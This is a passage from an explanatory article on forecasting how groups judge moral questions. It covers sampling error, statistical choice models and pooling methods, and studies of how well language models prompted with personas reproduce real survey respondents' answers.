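All six models did worse than the independent draws, in which a simulated person's answer to each question is unrelated to their other answers. The copula, a statistical method that also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related, came close to a real sample. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma and Gemini produced simulated people who clustered around typical sets of answers. On the election survey, the other three models tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

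This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the statistical baselines used human answers and the models did not. Kumagae and Kaneko even fitted the baselines to the same respondents they used for the evaluation, but this made little difference. When they refitted the baselines on separate people from the same groups, every model still did worse than every baseline, except that Llama 3.3 70B matched the independent draws on the election survey. But a pollster who already has 100 real people's answers to 100 questions hardly needs a simulation, so the baselines are best read as a standard for the models to reach.

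Larger models and more reasoning mostly narrowed the gap. On a smaller set of groups from the election survey, GPT-5.4 scored 1.26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.25, slightly better than the independent draws at 1.27. GPT-5.4 nano improved from 1.39 to 1.25 when it reasoned at length before answering. But on the World Values Survey, Gemini 3.1 Pro did a little worse than the smaller Flash-Lite. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of three at most, helped every model on both surveys. No setting matched the copula, though newer and stronger models may well do better.

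Measures that take one question at a time miss this failure almost entirely. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers until the share choosing each answer matched the human share on every question. The models' Jensen-Shannon distances on the World Values Survey were then as small as the baselines', but the models' coverage gaps stayed between 1.13 and 1.15. This doesn't harm a forecast of how a group would answer one question, but it matters to anyone who interviews simulated people one by one or counts how many of those who excuse the sibling also hold some other view.

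### The error a perfect forecast would show

Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because researchers compare its predictions with a sample of people and not with the whole group. If n people answer and the true share is p, the sample's share will on average miss the truth by roughly

0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true share is 50%, random sampling alone makes a survey's estimate wrong by an average of about 5.6 percentage points with 50 respondents and 1.8 with 500. For a subgroup of 30, about what a 150-person national sample might contain, the average error is over 7 points.

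Measured gaps between groups are noisier still, because both samples contribute error. If two groups are each evenly split, samples of 50 people from each will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, so a model that correctly predicted no gap would appear to be off by that much.

Sampling error makes it harder to tell good models from bad ones. With 50 respondents in each of the 70% and 50% groups from the example, a perfect forecast would have a mean absolute error of about 5.4 points, and the overall-average baseline about 10.4. If the groups were only 5 points apart, around 50%, the errors would be roughly 5.6 and 6.0. A test with only a handful of questions could not reliably detect that difference, so testing small groups requires either many respondents or many questions.

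One way to estimate the noise is to split the human sample in half at random and measure how well one half predicts the other. But two halves of a 50-person group would differ by about 11 points on average, twice the error of a perfect forecast tested on all 50, because each half has only 25 people and both are noisy. A model can therefore predict a group better than one half of the sample predicts the other and still have plenty of room to improve.

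### When people change their own answers

People also answer the same moral question differently at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of elderly relatives who depended on them. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the positions shuffled to make them harder to recognize.

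In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On the three repeated pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three pairs that divided them, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. They were least consistent when the two patients came out nearly equal under the weights that Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices. Someone who predicted a participant's usual answer to a divisive pair would still have been wrong about one time in eight.

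The samples were small and mostly American, and the kidney decisions were hypothetical. But an earlier experiment by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the team, and another colleague had a similar result. It asked participants whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five others in several dilemmas. When asked again, 8 to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched between "should" and "should not".

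This kind of wavering is much less of a problem for group forecasts, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose that on any given day 14% of people on each side give the opposite of their usual answer. In a group where 70% usually say yes, the share saying yes will be 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14, or about 64%. A group that is usually split evenly stays at 50%, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 20 points to about 14. But a survey the following week would again find roughly 64% in the first group, even though different people would be departing from their usual answer, so a model could learn to predict that number well.

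Wavering does matter when a majority is narrow. For one of the divisive pairs, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that so much instability makes it hard to be sure A was really the favourite. Changes of mind also don't cancel out if everyone moves in the same direction, for example after a scandal in the news.

### Predictable groups, unpredictable members

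The most severe limit on predicting individuals is that demographics are weak predictors of their answers. This can be true even when groups clearly differ, as in the example with 70% and 50%. Across both groups, 60% say yes, so the total variance in the answers is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Each group's share lies 0.10 from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.10² = 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 0.01/0.24, or about 4%, of the variance, and the other 96% is disagreement among members of the same group.

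In real surveys, people's demographics and politics often explain little of the variation in their answers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) examines 42 questions from the European Social Survey. Within countries, the median correlation between people's answers and the best combination of their age, gender, education, income and left-right position was 0.21, which means that these traits explained about 4% of the variation. For the most predictable question, on how people feel about their household income, the correlation was 0.47, or 22% of the variation. In Chen and colleagues' US data, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but only 1.5% in confidence in banks.

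Demographics also explain little of the variation in moral judgements of everyday behaviour. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten sets of subjective ratings, such as how offensive a comment is, and found that information about the raters never explained more than 10.6% of the variation. In one set, people mostly from the United States rated how socially acceptable various acts were. Their demographics explained 9.7% of the variation and the act they were judging explained about a third, which left more than half unexplained. By contrast, personal information explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election. That information included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and Hu and Collier suggest that polarization has made votes unusually predictable.

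A weak signal might still be useful if a model could learn to combine it with the details of each case. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of how polite, offensive, intimate, safe or positive various texts were. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but an arbitrary identification number improved them far more. For new people, demographics added almost nothing. The researchers found that the earlier improvement came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them as individuals. A stronger model might extract more from demographics, but it would still be limited by the information they contain.

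Direct information about a person's values improves predictions much more than demographics do. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), removing demographic details from prompts that already described a person's values lowered a model's average accuracy across 12 countries only from 90.78% to 90.54%.

Forecasts for groups can still be accurate. In the example, guessing "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time in Group A and 50% in Group B, or 60% overall. Knowing which group each person belongs to doesn't raise that figure, since no other guess does better in either group. Yet a survey of 1,000 people in each group would typically put both shares within about 1.3 points of the truth and clearly show the gap between them, because the individual quirks that make one person hard to predict largely average out over a thousand.

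The ecological fallacy is treating a fact about a group as a fact about its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give the example that how women rate texts on average does not necessarily explain how an individual woman rates them. Adding components for demographic groups to their model of individual raters did not significantly improve its predictions of who would find a comment toxic.

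The fallacy can even reverse the direction of a relationship. Take two invented regions:

| Region | Share who attend church | Attenders who excuse the sibling | Others who excuse the sibling | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| South | 20% | 30% | 50% | 46% |

The more religious region is more forgiving, although in both regions churchgoers are less forgiving than their neighbours. A model trained only on regional averages would predict each region correctly but get the effect of religion backwards.

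## Estimating a group's weights from its choices

The toy calculation about Northerners and Southerners started from known weights. A real group's weights are unknown, so researchers infer them from people's choices, usually with a random-utility model. This model gives each option a score based on its features, adds a random term for everything the analyst can't see, and assumes that people pick the option with the highest total.

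### From choices to weights

If x is the list of an option's features and θ the list of weights, the score is the weighted sum

θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

and the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x_A − θ·x_B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Boerstler and colleagues used this model to estimate how much each participant cared about the features of kidney patients.

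For the brother's fees, suppose the brother's gain counts towards calling the refusal wrong and the children's loss counts against it. A researcher shows a group two versions of the request (all figures are invented). The brother gains 8 points in both, while the children lose 4 in one and 7 in the other. In the first version 69% call the refusal wrong, and in the second 40% do. Running the logistic function backwards converts these shares into leads of about 0.8 and −0.4:

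8θ_brother − 4θ_children = 0.8

8θ_brother − 7θ_children = −0.4

Three extra points of loss lowered the lead by 1.2, so each point of loss lowers it by 0.4, and each point of the brother's gain must then raise it by 0.3. In this group, three points of loss to the children cancel out four points of gain to the brother. The weights also predict responses to a version nobody has seen. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, the lead is 0.7, so about 67% should call the refusal wrong.

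With more than two versions, no pair of weights will match every share exactly. A computer then searches for the weights that make people's actual answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

Doubling both weights would leave their ratio unchanged but move the two shares from 69% and 40% to 83% and 31%. Small weights can therefore mean that members waver or disagree with one another, even if they care deeply about both values. The ratio of two weights is a safer basis for comparing groups than either weight alone.

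### Sharing information between people

Fitting separate weights for each group works when the groups are large but is unreliable when they are small. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted separate weights for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, in effect treating each person as a group. The model had 23 features, mostly counts of character types such as pregnant women and dogs, but the average visitor had judged only about 14 dilemmas. With fewer answers than weights, many different sets of weights can fit one person's answers equally well.

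Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. They also ran simulations with 20 artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted and true weights produced the same collective winner among five options 84% of the time. With 20 features, they did so 75% of the time.

A hierarchical model gets more out of the same answers by assuming that people in a group resemble one another, and that groups do too:

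person's weights = group's weights + individual deviation

group's weights = common average + group deviation

The model estimates all of these together, including the typical size of the deviations. A person's estimated weights are close to their group's after they have answered three dilemmas, but depend almost entirely on their own answers after three hundred.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) estimated people's weights from Moral Machine data in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They reduced the characters and road conditions to 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old", "doctor" and "non-human", so a choice about a girl is also evidence about how people weigh an elderly woman. Their model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who favour infants also favour pregnant women, a choice about one is evidence about the other.

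Kim and colleagues sampled between 4 and 128 respondents, fitted the hierarchical model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the number of respondents grew, but those of a rival model that gave every person separate weights did not, because it didn't use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model also outperformed models that gave everyone the same weights. In a further check on 1,727 Americans, respondents took longer over dilemmas that were close calls according to the model, although response times had not been used to fit it.

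This accuracy test treated all the sampled respondents as a single group. The result is good evidence that strangers' answers help predict the choices of a person who has answered few dilemmas. It doesn't show whether the model can distinguish old people from young ones, or Danes from Japanese.

### Partial pooling

The same idea works for simple shares. Suppose 8 of the 10 members of a small religious community in a survey call the refusal wrong, compared with 60% of the population. Reporting 80% puts a lot of trust in ten people, and reporting 60% ignores them. Partial pooling adds the population rate to the data as if it were a number of extra answers, called the prior. If the prior is worth 20 answers, 12 of those are "wrong", and the estimate is

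(8 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 20/30, or about 67%

In general, with y "wrong" answers from n people, a population rate of p₀ and a prior worth κ answers,

estimate = (y + p₀κ) / (n + κ)

If 80 out of 100 members had called it wrong, the estimate would be 77%, because the same 20 extra answers matter less when added to 100. If the survey had included no members, the estimate would stay at 60%.

The analyst can estimate κ from the survey, which shows how much groups tend to differ. In the standard version of this model, a prior worth 20 answers means that the groups' true shares typically lie about 11 points from 60%. If they typically lay only 5 points away, the prior would be worth about 95 answers.

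Pooling reduces error on average, but it also shrinks the gaps between groups. If only 4 of 10 members of a second community call the refusal wrong, its pooled estimate is 53%, and the measured gap of 40 points shrinks to 13. With samples this small, most of the measured gap may well have been chance. But if the two communities really are 40 points apart, pooling removes most of that difference from the estimates. Pooling does worst for small groups that really are unusual, and those are often the groups a forecaster wants to know about.

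### Matching the census

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, combines partial pooling with population counts. The analyst divides the population into cells, such as women over 60 with a degree, and fits a model in which each cell borrows from cells that share its attributes. This cell would borrow from other women, other people over 60 and other graduates. The last step weights each cell's estimate by the number of people in it:

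group's share = sum of (people in cell × predicted share in cell) / people in group

Suppose 40% of graduates over 60 and 60% of non-graduates over 60 call the refusal wrong. If 60% of the people over 60 in the survey are graduates, the raw average for that age group is 48%. If the census shows that only 25% of people over 60 are graduates, the corrected figure is 55%, so a majority of the age group calls the refusal wrong.

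*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that the results become less stable when the analyst has to estimate the population counts. The correction also only covers attributes that the analyst has counts for. MRP could correct for the Moral Machine's surplus of young people, but not for its participants' interest in online games about car crashes, because no census records that interest.

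Howard Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, used a Korean survey of media habits to compare ten methods of estimating how many people in each of 14 sex and age groups use services such as YouTube or messaging apps. The groups were themselves the cells, so there was nothing to reweight. With 100 respondents, the partial-pooling model was about as accurate as separate group averages would have been with 384.

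The multilevel model could also estimate groups missing from the sample. As the number of respondents from other groups grew from 50 to 800, its average error for a missing group fell from 11.1 to 4.6 points, because the added data improved its estimate of how usage varies with age and sex. Answers simulated by a language model did badly as a fixed prior for a missing group, with an error of about 14 points however many real people took part. But when Howard Kim added simulated answers to the multilevel model as a predictor, those from Google's Gemini cut its error for missing groups by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and by 0.9 with 800. Those from EXAONE, another language model, helped much less. Media habits probably follow age more closely than moral views do, so pooling by age and sex may help less with the brother's fees.

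These models also produce uncertainty ranges, an advantage over a bare percentage, but the ranges can be too narrow. In the Korean test, ranges meant to contain the full survey's figure 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data made this worse because the ranges shrank while the errors from the model's simplifications remained.

### Do values add up?

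In a weighted sum, each feature counts the same regardless of which other features are present. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested this assumption on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two sets of pedestrians. They compared simple choice models with a neural network, a program that can learn combinations of features without anyone specifying them.

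| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both together | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Simple model after four rounds of added rules | 76.8% |
| Looking up the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly the best possible score for a model that ignores who is answering, since people disagree about the same dilemma. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the lookup used the same answers it was predicting. The plain weighted sum comes within 1.2 points of the network, which beat the simple models only when it had a lot of data. The sum is probably the better choice for a group with a few hundred respondents.

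To find out what the sum was missing, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed from the network's. Comparing the sum directly with the data would have led them to investigate noise. In the dilemma with the largest raw error, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently let four people die to save a dog and three cats, while in 44 very similar dilemmas only 11 to 26% did.

The comparison with the network revealed several rules that a plain sum can't express. Respondents gave humans a general priority over animals, beyond the value of each character, but largely withheld it from criminals. They also penalized a child for crossing illegally less when she was alone than when she was with an adult, presumably because an adult should know better. Suppose a girl is on one side and an old woman on the other, and the researcher adds an identical adult to each side. The two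 adults cancel out in a weighted sum, so the prediction stays the same. Respondents treated the two dilemmas alike only when the girl's side was crossing legally.

Agrawal and colleagues then registered their predictions and tested them in new experiments with about 2,000 people. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28% less often than they saved other people. Three of the four differences predicted for children crossing illegally also appeared.

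In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked people how a country should end a war when bombing civilians would save a larger number of conscripted soldiers. Participants could choose any of several points between sparing every civilian and saving every soldier, and many chose a compromise. Their choices across 21 versions satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a strict test of consistency that checks whether a person's choices could all come from maximizing a single function.

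This supports the idea that people weigh values against each other, but it is evidence against modeling their choices as a weighted sum of lives. If each civilian sacrificed always saved 1.5 soldiers, a weighted sum would favor sparing every civilian when a civilian counts for more than 1.5 soldiers, and sparing none when a civilian counts for less. A compromise makes sense if each additional life saved on one side counts for a little less than the one before. Analysts who anticipate this can build it in with curved features, such as the square root of the number saved.

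Some people may not decide by adding up weighted features. Participants interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) ranked the features of kidney patients by importance, and some awarded points, but they also described ways of deciding that a linear model can't easily represent. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) instead builds its models from the rules of thumb people use. These models were highly accurate on kidney decisions, though the two human studies had only 15 and 40 participants.

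### Do weights stay the same?

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of kidney choices and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, logistic models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs. Each model was fitted to only about 60 choices, and even when the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89.3% of pairs. Having too little data could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement, and the rest suggests that people's ways of deciding shifted between sessions.

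Random shifts like these partly cancel out across a group, but changes that depend on the topic do not. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind constructs new weights for each situation. If so, people would probably give less weight to civilians who had supported the war. Yao and colleagues' finding that conformity and self-direction swap places between questions of law and questions of personal life also suggests that weights depend on the topic. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether weights learned from car crashes can predict judgements in other moral dilemmas. Until someone does, a forecaster has little reason to apply those weights to family loans.

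### Is there an order to find?

Any model that gives each option one score assumes transitivity. For example, if betraying a friend is worse than disobeying a parent, and disobeying a parent is worse than making an unfair decision, then betraying a friend must be worse than making an unfair decision. People's answers vary from day to day, so one intransitive set of answers is weak evidence against this assumption. Regenwetter and colleagues, in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, therefore tested whether each person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, with different rankings used on different occasions. Everyone's choices were consistent with such a mixture, although people differed enormously from one another.

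Groups are harder. Suppose three people rank loyalty, fairness and security in these orders:

| Person (invented example) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Loyalty | Fairness | Security |
| Ben | Fairness | Security | Loyalty |
| Caro | Security | Loyalty | Fairness |

Suppose two out of three people in a group put loyalty above fairness, two out of three put fairness above security, and two out of three put security above loyalty. These majorities form a circle, which no set of group scores can reproduce. A logistic model with one group score per value fits best when it gives all three values the same score, so it predicts 50% for each comparison when the real figure is 67%. A hierarchical model can avoid this error if it keeps each person's weights separate and averages their predicted choices afterwards.

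A test of language models showed the opposite problem, an order that exists only in the average. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose the worse of two moral violations. All ran without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have since replaced several of them. Each model completed 12 sets of comparisons, which varied in how severe the violations were and which one came first. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single order at least loosely, and only 13 fitted a mixture of orders. But averaging each model's 12 sets produced a neat ranking for four of the five models, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets.

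Researchers who survey people should fit the model to each person's answers before averaging, because a single set of group weights may not describe anyone in the group.

### Features nobody coded

All of these models depend on a list of features that somebody chose. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine's list includes gender and profession, which arguably shouldn't decide who lives, but leaves out the probability and degree of harm. When a description omits something important, respondents may fill it in. If older people assume that the brother once helped the sibling through a hard time and younger people don't, a model without that feature will estimate a higher weight on loyalty for older people.

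With a good list of features, the weights are easy to read and dispute. Anyone can see that three points of loss to the children offset four points of gain to the brother, and ask for a new survey if that seems wrong. But suppose the brother asks the sibling to take in their ageing mother instead of paying his fees. The model has no weight for a duty to a parent and no rule for converting a lost bedroom into points of loss to the children. It can't forecast the choice until someone codes those features and collects choices in which they vary.

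## Language models asked to answer as a member of a group

A language model can work from a description of a new case in ordinary words, such as a brother asking his sibling to take in their mother, whereas a model built on coded features can't make a forecast until someone codes the case. Researchers and companies therefore describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would, a technique called persona prompting. They do this for many simulated people, known as a silicon sample, and treat the answers as a survey.

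### From a description to a forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people over 60 would judge the brother's fees. The researcher writes descriptions of people over 60, such as a retired nurse of 67 who lives in a small town and goes to church every week. The attributes can come from a census, from real survey respondents or from the researcher's imagination. Each description goes into a prompt with the case and the permitted answers. The researcher then reads off the model's probability for each answer, or has the model write an answer and records it. The last step is to average over the descriptions, counting each in proportion to how common such people are:

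group's share = sum of (type's share of the group × probability of the answer for that type)

| People over 60 (invented figures) | Share of the group | Probability of "refusing is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| City, with a degree | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| City, no degree | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Countryside | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The forecast is 0.104 + 0.168 + 0.300, or about 57%. If the same three types among people under 30 had probabilities of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48, their forecast would be 45%, which is 12 percentage points lower.

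Suppose the researcher records only the model's most likely answer for each description. Every simulated person over 60 condemns the refusal and every simulated person under 30 excuses it, so the gap grows from 12 points to 100. Drawing answers at random according to the model's probabilities would bring the gap back to about 12 points, but only if those probabilities are as spread out as human opinion. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.97 will produce near-unanimous groups even with random draws.

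*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that even with the right mix of people, estimates stay biased if simulated people of a given sex, age and region answer differently from real ones. For example, census weights can correct the share of rural pensioners in a sample but not errors in their simulated answers.

The alternative is to ask the model directly for a distribution. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving models a demographic profile and asking for either one answer or a probability for every answer. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the ten General Social Survey questions described earlier and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries and subjects such as immigration, religion and whether disputed acts are justifiable.

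| Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers | One answer | A probability for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, four models | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| World Values Survey, three models | 0.27 to 0.38 | 0.037 to 0.046 |

The second row leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to return a usable distribution 85% of the time. For the other models, requesting a distribution was clearly better. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a divergence of 0.011 means the predicted share is off by about 12 points, and 0.023 means about 17, so Chen and colleagues are generous in describing the best results as essentially the human distribution.

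Chen and colleagues trace the idea of silicon samples to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), who showed in *Out of One, Many* that a language model given demographic descriptions could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Study and asked it to rate, as each person, how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied too little from person to person. The ratings also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results three months apart. That model is obsolete, but tests of newer ones have found the same lack of variety.

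### How close the overall averages come

The best evidence for silicon samples (simulated survey respondents) concerns whole populations. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a test by Verasight, a polling company with a commercial interest in the answer. The simulated respondents' overall approval rating for President Trump was off by about four points, which Verasight judged only slightly worse than the difference expected between two human surveys.

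Approval of a president is easy to predict because polls on it appear every week and the model's training text is full of them. Results on other subjects have been much worse. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) simulated 1,000 members of a Pew Research Center US panel, using 63 questions from 2019 on economic inequality. They also simulated 1,513 US respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, using 27 questions on national identity, immigration and trust in institutions. For each person, a model received eight of their answers to other questions and, in some conditions, up to 15 demographic facts. The main tests used eleven openly available models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

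Without the demographic facts, the models' estimates for the whole sample were off by 22 to 51 points. This error is the percentage of respondents who would have to change their answer for the estimated distribution to match the actual one. Adding the demographic facts improved the typical model's estimate by less than one point. A simple regression trained on other panelists' answers to the same question was off by about 2 points.

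Part of this error may come from how Wang and colleagues obtained the answers. They calculated how likely each model was to produce the exact wording of every answer option, whereas Chen and colleagues got better results from models that wrote out a distribution. The regression also had the advantage of learning from people who had already answered the question, which isn't possible when a question is new. But the difference is large enough that it is unsafe to assume a silicon sample will at least get the overall average right.

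The artificial respondents in Pew's own experiment were "digital twins", and Smith found their estimates to be poor. For each twin, a language model filled in new questionnaires as one real panelist, using that person's demographic profile and earlier answers.

An improvement in the overall average is little evidence that a model knows how the people it simulates think. Wang and colleagues gave each simulated person a randomly chosen stranger's demographic profile, so that a young Catholic renter might get the profile of a retired atheist homeowner. For the eleven openly available models, the estimates for the whole sample improved about as much as they did with the correct profiles. When the models had no earlier answers to go on, either kind of profile improved these estimates by 8 to 10 points. Apparently, seeing any profile moves a model towards more realistic survey answers.

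### Whose answers come out worst

Errors are larger for some groups than for others. Ratto compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models did worse than the overall-average baseline, and they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In Verasight's test, estimates for Hispanic and Black respondents were off by about 15 points on average, nearly four times the error in overall approval. For small subgroups, the error reached 30 points. But Pew's twins were also inaccurate for Republicans, who are hardly a small or disadvantaged group.

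Some of the error is sampling noise in the human data. Among many small subgroups, a few survey results will be far off by chance, so the 30-point errors look worse than they are. Noise is a poor explanation for the rest, because Republicans and people without a university degree each make up a large part of any US survey.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, a paper from September 2026, found that conditioning a model on demographic attributes moved its predictions towards the answers of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. If this is common, adding a minority ethnicity to a prompt could make the estimate for that group worse.

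### Exaggerated gaps and vanishing gaps

Recent tests seem to disagree on how silicon samples distort the differences between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate these differences and make some answers look nearly universal. Chen and colleagues also found exaggeration. Political views explained 60 to 69% of the variation in simulated Americans' attitudes to gender roles, compared with 10% among real Americans, and up to 67% of the variation in their confidence in banks, compared with 1.5%.

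Wang and colleagues found the opposite. They identified 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew data that were at least 5 points wide and unlikely to be due to chance. Given the full demographic profile, the typical model reproduced 42% of them and missed 55%, and its gaps were about a fifth of their real size. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority. Although the prompts stated each person's race, seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression put them 17 points apart.

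| Study | What the model received | How it answered | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Demographic profile and earlier answers | One answer per person | Exaggerated |
| Chen and colleagues | Five to seven demographic attributes | One answer, or a stated distribution | Exaggerated |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 15 demographic facts and eight earlier answers | Probabilities read off | Flattened |

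The amount of personal detail probably doesn't explain why Pew's researchers and Wang and colleagues got opposite results, since both supplied demographic profiles and earlier answers. Wang and colleagues also ran some models without the earlier answers, and those models reproduced about as many of the real differences as they had with them.

The form of the answer is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that recording a single answer per person, as Pew did, can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity, and that other ways of collecting answers might have enlarged the small gaps they found. The same arithmetic turned 12 points into 100 in the example of the brother's fees. But the form of the answer can't be the whole explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave distributions instead of single answers, Chen and colleagues' measure of exaggeration barely changed on the World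 Values Survey and rose slightly on the General Social Survey. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by more than half on the World Values Survey.

The results also depend on which gaps a study counts. Wang and colleagues examined only differences that were clearly present in the human data, so they could see a model shrink or reproduce a gap but not invent one between groups who agree. Chen and colleagues included questions on which the groups hardly differed, where almost any error by the model counts as exaggeration. In up to 41% of comparisons on the World Values Survey, a model produced a gap of at least 25 points where real people differed by at most 10.

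Chance probably inflated Chen and colleagues' figures somewhat. They measured each gap as the difference between the highest and lowest groups, and they simulated only about 100 respondents per question, while the human gaps came from the full surveys. If 100 people in five equal groups answered by tossing coins, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by about 26 percentage points. So the finding that models inflate gaps two- to fourfold is less certain than it looks, but such noise can't plausibly turn 1.5% of the variation into 67%.

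One flaw can also produce both errors at once. Suppose people rate how wrong the refusal is from 1 to 10, their ratings roughly follow a bell curve, and a forecaster counts everyone above the midpoint of 5.5. Suppose also that a model gets every group's average rating exactly right but makes members too similar to one another. The typical distance from the group's average (the standard deviation) is 2 points among real people and half a point among simulated ones.

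| Group | Average rating | Real people above the midpoint | Simulated people above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40% | 16% |
| B | 6 | 60% | 84% |
| C | 7 | 77% | over 99% |
| D | 8 | 89% | over 99% |

Groups A and B are on opposite sides of the midpoint, so their gap grows from 20 points to 68. C and D are on the same side, so their 12-point gap disappears. Belonging to A or B also explains 50% of the variation, up from about 6%, although the averages have not moved. This fits Smith's observation that exaggerated differences occur alongside answers that look nearly universal.

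Ratto's results suggest that the topic also matters. The three models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. The models sometimes distorted the same group differently on the same question.

In Wang and colleagues' test, the typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as their savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes, such as what people think the government should do. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. The split between circumstances and attitudes was exploratory, and Ratto's results do not fully fit it, because the models in that study erased differences in access to services and other lived experience. Perhaps income is a better guide to whether someone owns shares than to whether they can get a doctor's appointment. Judgements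 about the brother's fees are attitudes, and Wang and colleagues' typical model reproduced differences in attitudes poorly.

A forecaster can't fix these errors by multiplying every simulated gap by the same number. A factor that shrinks an exaggerated political gap would also shrink a religious gap that is already too small. Some gaps also have the wrong sign. In the Pew data, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring adequate income in retirement. With religion in the prompt, seven of the eleven models made atheists more likely to say this. About a quarter of the religious differences that the models detected pointed the wrong way, compared with fewer than a tenth of the income differences they detected.

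### The label and the person

Wang and colleagues swapped demographic profiles at random to check where the simulated differences come from. Each simulated person combined one real panelist's eight answers with another's profile. The researchers grouped the predictions by the profile in the prompt and, separately, by the attributes of the panelist who gave the eight answers.

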